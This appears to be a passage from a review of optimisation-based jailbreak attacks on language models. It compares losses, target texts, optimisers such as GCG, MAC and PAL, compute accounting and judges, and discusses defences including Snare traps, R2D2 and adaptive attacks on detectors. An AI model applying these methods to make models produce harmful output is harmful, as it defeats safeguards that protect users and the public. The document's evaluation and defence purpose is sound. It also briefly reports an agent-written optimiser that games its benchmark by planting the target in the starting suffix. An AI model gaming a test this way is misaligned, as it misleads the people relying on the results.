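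The two mechanisms may be connected. In Arditi and colleagues' test on Qwen, the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction normally attended to the harmful instruction. When the adversarial suffix was added, they attended to the suffix instead and contributed much less to refusal.

### A signal without an answer

Internal measurements can distinguish suffixes that all lead to refusals, whereas a judge gives them the same score. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif found that the link between dominance and universality held even when they measured dominance only on refused requests. The measurement requires only one run over the prompt and no generated answer. The token-forcing loss can also rank such suffixes, but it needs a target text.

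A tester may not need to run the whole model. *Refusal Before Decoding* (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict refusal from activations in intermediate layers. On two models with three and four billion parameters, searches guided by probes matched or beat ordinary AutoDAN, and probes in early layers cut the search time by about half.

### Using the same signals for defence

Developers can try to make refusal harder to suppress. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that training a model on refusals with varied openings can spread refusal over more directions and weaken attacks that erase only one. This training would probably also make a loss based on a single direction less useful, although an attacker could add more directions to the loss.

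Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif tested a defence that needs no training. They ranked the connections from the user's message to the template tokens by attention weight and scaled the top 1% down to a tenth of their strength. This can be done without knowing which part of the message is the suffix. On 1,500 GCG prompts, the defence cut the success rate from 60% to 9% on Gemma-2, 16% on Qwen2.5 and 24% on Llama-3.1. Scores on two tests of general ability fell by at most 2.2 percentage points. The researchers had optimised all the suffixes against the unmodified models, so the results don't show how well the defence would work against suffixes optimised to defeat it.

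## Which choice works best for the same amount of computation?

For the same amount of computation, a better target text has helped more reliably than a different loss, and the best optimisers have beaten GCG only modestly. The evidence comes mainly from two 2026 papers, *Claudini* and Ben-Tov and Sharif's paper on TROPT. Most other papers changed several things at once, so their results don't show which change helped. GCG++ changed the loss, the sampling of candidates and the first token of the target, while Thompson and Sklar changed the loss, the optimiser and the length of the prompt. Each group also chose its own requests and judge, so the gains can't be ranked across papers.

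### Why success rates rarely compare

Two attacks' success rates on the same model can measure different things. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published claim that an attack called Generation Exploitation beats GCG on Llama-2-13B by 89% to 31%. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged, draws 392 responses to it under varied sampling settings, and uses a scoring model to pick the response most likely to count as a success. GCG's rate is based on one response per request. If a request succeeds 1% of the time, 392 attempts will include at least one success 98% of the time.

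To test how well repetition works by itself, Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama-2-7B, 50 times each at a high temperature. They got at least one success on 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak method in the study that supplied those requests had scored 88%, under a similar judge. A method that makes many attempts should therefore be compared with a baseline that makes just as many. The 83% doesn't show that the model was unsafe, because many of the requests were mild, such as a question about using dating apps.

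Using the same judge doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. If the true success rate is $\alpha$, the expected measured rate is

$$\text{TPR} \times \alpha + \text{FPR} \times (1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge accepts and FPR is the share of failures that it accepts. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two models on which attacks truly succeed half the time, and a judge that is right about 80% of the responses from each. The measured rates are 60% and 46%. This happens if, for instance, the judge accepts 90% of successes and 30% of failures on one model, but 76% and 16% on the other. The same thing can happen with two attack methods, because some losses lead to answers that are harder to judge.

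The choice of judge can change which model appears more vulnerable. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, applied eight judges to the same 1,040 responses to GCG prompts, half from Llama-2 and half from Llama-3. GCG's success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the judge and model. One classifier gave rates of 4.4% for Llama-2 and 1.9% for Llama-3, while another gave 3.5% and 7.7%. One human annotator's labels gave 4.2% and 5.0%, which is no clear difference. The scoring threshold also mattered. One judge scored responses from 1 to 5, and counting only 5s as successes, rather than scores of 3 or higher, cut the rate from 4.6% to 1.3%.

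### Counting the cost

Many papers give each method the same number of steps, but steps of different methods can require very different amounts of computation. Beyer and colleagues counted the floating-point operations (individual arithmetic calculations) used by attacks on Llama-3.1-8B. A GCG step took $3.3 \times 10^{14}$ operations, and a step of the REINFORCE version of GCG took $1.4 \times 10^{15}$. Five hundred REINFORCE steps therefore require about as much computation as 2,100 ordinary GCG steps.

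Running time is a poor measure of computation because it also depends on the software. Ben-Tov and Sharif ran GCG with identical settings in their own code and in a popular standalone version. Both ran for 500 steps and reached nearly the same average loss, but one took about 60 minutes and the other 149.

Both TROPT and *Claudini* count operations in the same way as *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024). For a model with $N$ parameters, not counting its embedding table, and a text of $n$ tokens, the approximate costs are

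$$F_{\text{forward}} = 2Nn, \qquad F_{\text{backward}} = 4Nn$$

Running the model takes a forward pass. Computing a gradient also takes a backward pass, which needs twice as much computation, so one gradient is equivalent to three runs. If $N$ is 8 billion and the prompt and target total 40 tokens, one run takes $6.4 \times 10^{11}$ operations. A GCG step needs one gradient and 512 candidate runs, or $3.3 \times 10^{14}$ operations, which is about the figure that Beyer and colleagues report.

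Nearly all of that computation goes to scoring candidates, so a method that scores fewer per step can take more steps. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's experiments, GCG scored 512 candidates per step, MAC 256, PAL 128 and RAL 32. Judging by the number of candidates alone, MAC can take about two steps with the computation GCG uses for one, PAL four and RAL sixteen. A comparison at equal steps would not account for this advantage.

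For searches on an open model, counting computation is a much fairer basis for comparison than counting steps or minutes. But the count leaves out work done before the search starts, such as tuning a method's settings or training a copy of the model to supply targets. It also doesn't suit a tester who pays per query and has no access to the weights.

### Fourteen optimisers with the same loss

In their first study, Ben-Tov and Sharif varied only the optimiser. They ran 14 search methods on Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-4-26B, using 15 harmful requests and three random seeds for each model. Every run minimised the standard token-forcing loss, started from a random 20-token suffix, and could use up to $3 \times 10^{17}$ operations, roughly as many as one GCG run as Zou and colleagues designed it. For each of the 180 combinations of model, request and seed, they ranked the methods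 by the lowest loss reached, then averaged the ranks.

PAL came first with an average rank of about 3, followed by MAC at 3.5, GCG at 4.5 and RAL at 5. MAC adds momentum to GCG by blending the current gradient with those from earlier steps. PAL changes how GCG samples candidates. Sitawarin and colleagues designed it to attack a closed model using gradients from an open one, but here it used the tested model's own gradients. RAL is PAL with random numbers in place of the gradient.

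In the paper's statistical test, two methods differ significantly if their average ranks are more than 1.48 apart. PAL's lead over GCG barely exceeds that threshold, while MAC's lead over GCG and PAL's lead over MAC fall short of it. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the test treats the 180 combinations as independent even though each request appears in 12 of them.

The researchers also combined PAL's sampling with MAC's momentum. When they added this method to the comparison, its average rank was 3.26, compared with 3.49 for PAL and 4.03 for MAC. That was the best rank of all, but the improvement over PAL and MAC was not significant.

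The ranking depended somewhat on the compute budget. At every budget tested, down to $10^{16}$ operations (a thirtieth of the full budget), PAL came first and MAC was in the top three. The order of all 14 methods at a tenth of the full budget had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the order at the full budget, but at a thirtieth the correlation was 0.58.

Beam-search methods caused part of that change. They build a suffix one token at a time, keeping several partial versions. They lowered the loss quickly and ranked better at small budgets, but then their progress stalled. These methods finish once the suffix reaches its full length, and some stopped before using a tenth of the budget. A tester could use the rest for further attempts. *Claudini* did this with one beam-search method, BEAST, which still finished far behind GCG, although on the harder task of forcing random text. Even at small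 budgets, the beam-search methods in Ben-Tov and Sharif's study remained behind PAL, MAC and RAL.

Ben-Tov and Sharif also tested the same 14 optimisers on a task unrelated to refusal, making a passage appear near the top of search results by changing how an embedding model represents it. The ranking of optimisers had a correlation of 0.94 with the ranking for chat models. PAL, MAC and GCG took the first three places, with no significant differences among them. This makes it less likely that PAL and MAC do well only because of some quirk of chat models.

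### One change at a time

In the second study, Ben-Tov and Sharif kept the optimiser fixed and changed the other parts of the method one at a time. They used MAC on Gemma-3-12B, again with 15 requests and three seeds. They added each of the 45 suffixes to 100 requests that the search hadn't used, and averaged the answers' StrongREJECT scores. This average measures universality, which is how well a suffix works on requests other than the one it was optimised on.

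| Change to the baseline | Median universality with one training request |
|---|---|
| Margin loss instead of the standard loss | Slightly below the baseline |
| Clamped loss instead of the standard loss | Below the baseline |
| Extra term for attention to the suffix | Slightly below the baseline |
| Extra term against the refusal direction | Slightly above the baseline |
| Target text from an unrestricted copy of the model | More than 1.5 times the baseline |
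| Distillation from the unrestricted copy | More than 1.5 times the baseline |
| Handwritten starting suffix | More than twice the baseline |
| Handwritten template around the request | Highest, with every suffix above 60% |

The margin loss, clamping, the attention term and the refusal-direction term all kept the standard target, and none gave a consistent gain. Replacing that target with the first 20 tokens of an answer from an unrestricted copy of the model raised the median and the whole range of scores. This result, from a newer model and a different optimiser, supports Zhu and colleagues' finding that the usual compliant opening limits attacks.

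Distillation, which matches the copy's probabilities at each position, also used an answer from the copy. It helped about as much as using the answer as an ordinary target. This suggests that most of the benefit comes from having a realistic answer as the target, which a tester can do with the token-forcing loss.

A handwritten starting suffix raised the median further but made the results much more variable. A tester could run several searches and keep the best suffix, but would then have to count the computation used by all of them.

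The template gave the highest scores, but the search contributed little to them. The model's average score on the held-out requests was 2% without any attack and 72% with the template containing a fixed, meaningless suffix. Optimising the suffix on one request added at most about six points. When the researchers optimised on ten requests, two versions of the attack scored lower than the template alone. If a paper introduced a new loss together with this template and compared the result only with an unmodified request, nearly all the apparent gain from the loss would come from the template.

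### What the second study leaves open

The loss results come from one model, one optimiser and settings that Ben-Tov and Sharif took from earlier papers. These settings could greatly affect how well the margin loss works. The study used a margin of 5, so each target token added to the loss until it was about 148 times as likely as the most likely alternative. It also gave the first token five times the usual weight. Sitawarin and colleagues used a margin of only 0.001 on open models, so the margin loss result is weak evidence about their version.

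The refusal-direction term may also be better than this comparison suggests. The paper that introduced it reported transfer results for the best of 50 suffixes, whereas Ben-Tov and Sharif compared medians, which can be unremarkable even if a loss occasionally produces an excellent suffix. StrongREJECT may also have missed some successes, as judges did in the original paper's tests.

The gains from better targets are larger and less likely to depend on such details, but the study measured them on only one model. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the benefit of selected targets varied widely between models, so developers of other models shouldn't expect the same factor of 1.5.

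### Testing optimisers on random text

*Claudini* isolates the optimiser further by removing the request. Its main task is to force ten random tokens with a 15-token suffix, using at most $10^{17}$ operations. With an ordinary target, a search may reach a low loss because the opening suits the model, the model's safety training is weak, or the suffix contains instructions on what to say. Using random text largely removes these influences, and the task needs no judge.

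To make the comparison fair, the paper gave 33 existing methods the standard loss and removed most of the parts designed for refusals, such as judges, refusal penalties and extra weight on the first token. AI agents then wrote new optimisers. They could read the existing methods' code and results, and each new version went through the same test. For comparison, the paper also ran an automatic search for better settings on 25 of the existing methods, with 100 trials each. The table shows average losses on new random targets.

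| Optimiser | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3-8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, default settings | 7.62 | 4.15 | 5.04 | 1.78 | 3.55 | 4.43 |
| GCG, tuned | 5.32 | 3.05 | 3.55 | 1.68 | 2.72 | 3.26 |
| Best existing method, default settings | 4.05 | 3.41 | 4.38 | 2.15 | 2.15 | 3.23 |
| Best existing method, tuned | 2.24 | 3.16 | 3.27 | 1.86 | 2.01 | 2.51 |
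| Agent-written method | 0.27 | 4.49 | 2.33 | 1.41 | 0.77 | 1.85 |

With tuning alone, GCG performed almost as well as the best existing method did at its default settings. A researcher who tunes a new method and compares it with untuned GCG could therefore report a gain of this size without improving the algorithm. The paper urges researchers to tune the baselines too.

The agent-written method tied with another agent-written version for the lowest average loss, but it wasn't best on every model. On Llama-2, it did worse than GCG at default settings, even though the agents had used Llama-2 during development. On Gemma-2-2B, Hu and colleagues' continuous method reached a loss of 0.27 at its default settings, compared with 1.41 for the agent-written method. The agents mostly combined existing ideas and adjusted settings, and the paper reports no fundamentally new algorithm.

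Even a low loss here can leave the model unlikely to produce the whole target. *Claudini* defines the loss as a sum over the target's tokens, but the reported values are almost certainly averages per token. A model that spread its probability evenly over 30,000 tokens would have a loss of about 10 on each random token, or about 100 on all ten. The weakest methods averaged between 13 and 18, which is much closer to the per-token figure. If the values are averages, a loss of 1.85 means a probability of about 16% for a typical token and about one in 100 million for the whole target. A loss of 0.27 means about 7% for the whole target. The best optimisers did much better than the others, but were often still far from forcing the text.

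Removing everything related to refusals puts some methods at a disadvantage because they depend on it. The REINFORCE version of GCG clearly beat ordinary GCG on harmful requests in Geisler and colleagues' tests, but it ranked near the bottom here. *Claudini* had replaced its judge with a score for how many target tokens the model's answers matched. A model rarely writes the right random token by chance, so the score probably gave the search almost no guidance. *Claudini* cautions that a low rank on this task doesn't make a method weak at the task it was designed for.

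### Do better optimisers carry over?

*Claudini* tested whether optimisers developed on random text also work on a realistic task, prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions hidden in untrusted text. For each of 50 harmless instructions, the attack had to make the model output one fixed word instead of an answer. On the 70-billion-parameter version, the best agent-written optimisers succeeded every time, compared with 82% for the best tuned existing method. The agents had not used this model or this task during development.

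In this test, the attacker only needs the model to produce the target text, so a better optimiser can turn a lower loss directly into success. The result doesn't show that the same optimisers would gain as much on requests where the model must go on to write a useful answer. The difference is also only nine instructions out of 50, though it's in the same direction on the 8-billion-parameter version, where the agents' best method reached 92%.

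Even on random targets, a low loss does not always mean a better optimiser. The GPT-5.5 agent's version took a shortcut by putting the target into the starting suffix. On Qwen-2.5-7B, it reached a loss of 0.04 on new random targets, the lowest of any agent's version, but it did worse than the best tuned existing method on the prompt-injection test.

### Success on one request or on many

A search that uses one request can overfit by finding a suffix that works well with the exact wording of that request but poorly with others. For example, the library assistant's tester might optimise suffixes on a request for a limerick about otters and then try them on a request about badgers. Suffix D gives the compliant opening a probability of 95% for otters and 2% for badgers, while suffix E gives 50% and 41%. The search selects D because its loss on the otter request is 0.05, compared with 0.69 for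 E. D is the right choice only if the tester doesn't need the suffix to work on other animals.

The loss on the training request can't reveal this problem because it doesn't show how well a method does on other requests. In a separate experiment in *Claudini*, an existing method reached a loss of 0.02 on its single training request and 0.91 on held-out requests. If those losses are averages per token, the typical probability of a target token was about 98% on the training request and 40% on the held-out ones.

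Optimising on several requests reduces overfitting, because a token that helps with only one of them barely lowers the total loss. Ben-Tov and Sharif repeated their second study with suffixes optimised on ten requests at once, using seven seeds. Universality rose for most versions of the attack that didn't use the template. The clamped loss and the attention term, which had fallen below the baseline with one request, reached about 1.5 times the baseline median. Targets from the unrestricted copy did best among these changes, at about 2.9 times the baseline median.

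So a loss that looks useless with one training request may help with ten. Clamping may help because the optimizer stops raising the probability of tokens that are already likely for one request and focuses on the requests where the loss is still high. The study didn't test this explanation, and seven seeds are too few to rank methods with similar scores.

The average loss over several requests isn't always the best way to choose a suffix. *Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei et al., 2026) generally got higher success on 200 test requests when it also considered how many training requests had a low loss and how high the worst losses were. However, it didn't match the number of floating-point operations across methods.

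Training on more requests also slows the search. Scoring a candidate on ten requests takes ten runs of the model, so with a fixed budget the search can take only about a tenth as many steps. The loss on any one request will usually be higher than if the search had used only that request. An optimiser that makes fast early progress is therefore more valuable here. Ben-Tov and Sharif's ranking at a tenth of the full budget suggests that PAL and MAC would remain good choices, although that ranking comes from searches on one request at a time.

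The best combination of changes can also depend on the number of training requests. When Ben-Tov and Sharif added the attention term to a target from the unrestricted copy, universality rose with one training request and fell with ten. A tester who wants to break one request can search on that request alone and follow the loss until the target appears. Finding a universal suffix means accepting slower progress on each request, and the tester should choose between losses by their success on requests left out of the search.

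## What does the choice of loss mean for testing a defence?

A failed token-forcing attack on a defended model shows only that one search found no suffix that makes one opening likely. Robustness is a stronger claim. A library assistant is robust if no suffix can make it likely to write a limerick, whatever the opening. The inequality that justifies token forcing gives only a lower bound on the chance of success, so when the target opening is unlikely, the chance of a limerick could still be low or high.

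A token-forcing attack may fail because the defence has made only the target text improbable. Suppose developers have trained the assistant not to write "Sure, here is a limerick". One suffix gives that opening a probability of 0.01 and gives "An otter who lived", the start of a limerick, a probability of 0.001. A second suffix gives the target a probability of 0.0001 and the otter line 0.4. The search keeps the first suffix because it makes the target more likely, so the tester sees almost no limericks, although the second would have started one in 40% of answers. Zhu and colleagues found evidence that refusal training doesn't generalise well to new openings, which suggests that this happens in practice.

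The other possibility is that suffixes which produce the target still exist, but the defence has made the loss so hard to minimise that the search can't find them.

### Gradient masking in image classifiers

Researchers met this second problem years earlier in image classification, where an attacker changes an image slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. A defence causes gradient masking if it leaves the attacker without a useful gradient. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one machine learning conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. Some used operations with no derivative, some added randomness, and some involved such long computations that the gradient vanished or exploded.

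The researchers approximated the missing derivatives, averaged gradients over the randomness, or rewrote the problem in other variables. This let them find misleading images that had existed despite the defences, and they broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partly.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) notes that an attacker may recover a useful gradient by choosing a different loss. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-tested thirteen defences and in most cases began by constructing a better loss function.

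Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of masking. One is that attacks that don't use gradients beat attacks that do. Another is that an attack still fails when it is allowed to change the image without limit. Other researchers began to treat the list as a conclusive test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that it can't be one, because the signs don't cover every case.

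The first of these signs is weaker evidence when the target is a language model. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's comparison, replacing GCG's gradient with random numbers worked about as well on ordinary chat models, so a gradient-free attack may do well whether or not a defence masks gradients. *May I have your Attention?* (2025), which examines why GCG fails against the prompt-injection defence SecAlign, likewise found that the average loss fell almost equally with and without gradient guidance.

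The second sign needs a substitute, because an attacker who can change every pixel can always fool a classifier, but there may be no prompt that gets a harmful answer from a well-defended model. A tester can try to force a harmless sentence that the model will write on request, such as "The sky is green". If the search can't force that sentence even with a long suffix, it is failing on a problem that has a solution. Success wouldn't rule out masking, since a defence might affect the loss only on harmful targets.

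### Training the model to recover

Qi and colleagues based a defence on their account of shallow safety alignment. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests whose answers begin with up to 100 tokens of harmful content and then switch to a refusal. Half the time, they left out the harmful part and trained the model on the refusal alone. Ordinary instructions in the training data helped preserve the model's other behaviour, and its win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

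| Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling 5 tokens of a harmful answer | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling 40 tokens of a harmful answer | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG on the same benchmark | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG on AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |

The training changes what the model writes after the opening, so it can work even if the token-forcing loss stays as easy to minimise as before. But it helped much less against GCG than against prefilling, perhaps because the training examples contained no adversarial suffixes. A tester who tried only prefilling would have estimated the remaining risk at under 5%.

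The protection also weakens further into the answer, which a target of "Sure, here is" would not reveal. *Any-Depth Alignment* reports that a Gemma-2-9B model with this kind of training refused 47% to 61% of the time, depending on the set of requests, after 500 tokens of a harmful answer had been prefilled. The ordinary version refused at most 1.3% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025 with stronger resistance to prefilling, refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens. In both tests, a refusal meant that a standard refusal phrase appeared in the next 50 tokens.

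### Training against the search itself

Another approach is to run the attack during training. *HarmBench* (2024) introduced R2D2, which keeps a pool of 180 adversarial prompts, continues the GCG search on a few of them at each training step, and trains the model to resist the updated prompts. GCG then succeeded on 5.9% of requests to the trained 7B model, compared with 31.8% for Llama-2-7B-Chat and 30.2% for the 13B version. R2D2 also improved resistance to every other attack in the test, but some of those gains were smaller.

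R2D2's 5.9% comes from the attack it was trained against. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* warns against relying on such a test, because a model can overfit to one attack, for instance by masking its gradients. R2D2's results on other attacks are therefore more informative than the 5.9%.

### A defence that sets traps

*Snare*, from February 2026, directly targets the attacker's loss. It selects 100 rare "trap" suffixes and fine-tunes a small add-on to the model so that a search is steered towards them. The training makes traps score better than similar suffixes. It also changes the gradient so that trap tokens rank first on the shortlist of replacements that GCG draws from. When a prompt contains a trap, the training makes a harmless answer that isn't a refusal more likely than the attacker's target, so an attacker who stops as soon as the refusals disappear will stop too early.

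If a suffix gets past the defence, the trap tokens in it may also show that it came from an automated search.

The developers tested five attacks on Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-13B with a benchmark of 100 requests. The average success rate fell from 53% to 1%, but they counted a jailbreak as a failed attack if the prompt contained a recognisable trap. The attacks actually produced 124 jailbreaks, and the defence traced 109 of them. If each attack tried every request on every model, 124 of 1,500 attempts succeeded, or about 8%.

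Leaving out the traced jailbreaks makes sense if the operator checks every prompt and blocks the flagged ones before the model answers. How many innocent prompts this would block depends on how often they contain a trap token, since one was enough to count as a trace. The paper suggests setting the threshold at the 80th percentile of scores on ordinary text. A threshold of zero at that percentile could mean flagging up to a fifth of ordinary prompts, although the true share may be much lower because the traps are rare.

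Two of the five attacks tested used objectives other than the standard loss, and they account for most of the jailbreaks. Transfer is Yang and colleagues' method, which states the opening in the prompt and scores only that opening's first tokens. JSAA comes from the work that Ben-Tov and Sharif identify as the source of the first-token loss.

| Attacks | Success without the defence | Jailbreaks with the defence | Untraced jailbreaks |
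|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, Probe and AutoDAN | 37% | 18 of 900 (2%) | 10 |
| Transfer and JSAA | 77% | 106 of 600 (18%) | 5 |

The defence cut jailbreaks by a factor of about 19 for the first group and about four for the second. Transfer alone produced 91 of the 124, all of them traced. The loss may not be the only reason for the difference, because these two attacks also rely on hand-chosen wording and were stronger to begin with. Even so, the defence seems to prevent jailbreaks best when the attacker minimises the loss that the defence was built to distort, and to depend more on tracing against other attacks.

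Only GCG on Qwen was tested with an attacker who knew about the defence. The attacker avoided between 20% and all of the trap suffixes but never succeeded on a sample of 25 requests. It is encouraging that the defence held even when the suffixes contained no traps. But GCG had succeeded on only four of 25 requests without the defence, and zero out of 25 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 11%. The attack also scored 64 candidates per step instead of the usual 512. Extending the search to 4,000 steps didn't help, as one would expect if the loss itself misdirects the search.

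None of these adaptive attackers changed the objective. A natural next test would use a judge to score the model's full answers, as REINFORCE does, since a trap that leads to harmless text would then earn no reward. Replacing the stopping rule might also help. On the defended Qwen and Llama models, every answer that AutoDAN accepted for containing no refusal was harmless, as were 96% of those on Vicuna, so an attacker who read the answers would know to continue.

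In a transfer test, prompts optimised on the undefended models had a success rate of zero on the defended ones. This would be good evidence against masking if the test counted all jailbreaks, but it seems to leave out traced ones. It also gives zero for prompts optimised on the defended models, although Transfer produced 91 jailbreaks on those models in the main experiment. It therefore isn't clear how many of the transferred prompts the models resisted.

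### What happens when attackers adapt

An adaptive attack is one designed for the specific defence being tested. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, re-tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. They used gradients, reinforcement learning, a genetic search guided by a language model, and a competition with more than 500 human participants. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time.

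| Defence | Approach | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Emphasise the user's task in the prompt | Above 95% |
| Circuit breakers | Train the model to disrupt harmful internal states | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Train the model to ignore injected instructions | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | Above 90% |
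| PIGuard | Screen text with a separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Run the model twice and compare its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The percentages come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defences. The attacks in the table used reinforcement learning or genetic search. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly with text. However, a gradient attack reached 96% and reinforcement learning 98% against RPO, a defence that adds a protective prompt optimised in advance against earlier attacks.

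Tests of circuit breakers show how much the choice of attack can matter. Geisler and colleagues raised the attack success rate against this defence from 2% with ordinary GCG to 48% by changing both the target and the loss, though that is still well below the 100% in the table. The set-ups differ, so these figures don't measure the effect of the loss alone, but a developer who had run only ordinary GCG would have overestimated the defence's robustness.

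Token forcing can also be part of an adaptive attack. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, tested four detectors that monitor a model's internal signals. They added a term to the token-forcing loss that favours prompts that look harmless to the detector. Against one of the four, HiddenDetect, 78% of attacks on Llama-2 and 90% on Vicuna succeeded without being detected. The team's own detector caught 85% of adaptive attacks on Vicuna, but the team also designed the attack, so an independent test could find a lower figure.

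### Do such tests overstate the risk?

One reply is that testing with full access and unlimited search overstates the danger to a deployed system. Someone attacking a commercial chatbot usually can't access the model's weights, pays for each query, and may lose the account after too many suspicious prompts. A defence that makes an attack take days instead of minutes could stop most real attackers and still fail a test that ignores how long the attack takes.

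Nasr and colleagues ask whether an attacker can break a defence at all, deliberately ignoring how much computing the attack takes. They argue that a defence isn't really secure if a cluster of processors can break it in a day. They do accept that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attackers.

Their results also limit what the reply can justify. The genetic search needed no gradients, and human participants succeeded in every case tested, even with limited information about the system. If a model's weights are public, any attacker can have full access to it. The reply therefore supports reporting the resources and access an attack needs, but it gives little reason to test only with a standard loss and a small budget.

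### What an evaluation should report

A reader first needs to know the target text, how the tester chose it, and the exact loss. A model may resist "Sure, here is" because its developers trained against those words, so a target chosen for the defended model is a harder test than one copied from an earlier paper. The definition of the loss should include any token weights and whether it is a sum or a mean, because readers can't interpret the values otherwise.

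The final loss and a prefilling baseline together help to explain why an attack failed.

| Final loss | Success with prefilling | Likely reason the attack failed |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The search didn't reach a target that would have worked |
| High | Low | The search failed, and the target was a poor one anyway |
| Low | Low | The model writes the target but doesn't go on to comply |
| Low | High | The suffix itself may be leading the answer astray |

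Only the third row is direct evidence that the model recovers after a compliant opening, and only for that opening. GCG's results on Qi and colleagues' trained model show that a low prefilling rate isn't an upper limit on the risk.

An evaluation should state how much computation the attack used, preferably with success rates for several amounts of computation, so that readers can tell whether the search had stopped improving. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends checking that doubling the number of iterations doesn't raise the success rate. If it doesn't, running the same search for longer is unlikely to help, but a different loss still might.

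A judge's errors can differ between a defended and an undefended model. For example, a judge that looks for refusal phrases may mislabel responses from a defence that replaces refusals with harmless answers, as *Snare* does. The report should therefore name the judge, give its scoring threshold and its error rates on a labelled sample, and count every jailbreak before subtracting those that a filter would catch. It should also give the number of responses sampled per prompt, because a model that rarely complies can look safe after one response but produce a jailbreak within a hundred.

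Testing a suffix on held-out requests shows whether it works beyond the requests used to find it. Defences need a similar check, since a model may have learned to refuse particular requests. *Snare*, for example, drew its training requests from the same 100-request benchmark it used for testing.

If a tester runs several attacks, reporting only the average success rate or the best attack's rate can hide much of the risk. Suppose one attack succeeds on half the requests and a second succeeds on the other half. Each has a success rate of 50%, but an attacker who tries both will succeed on every request. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* therefore recommends counting the inputs on which at least one attack worked.
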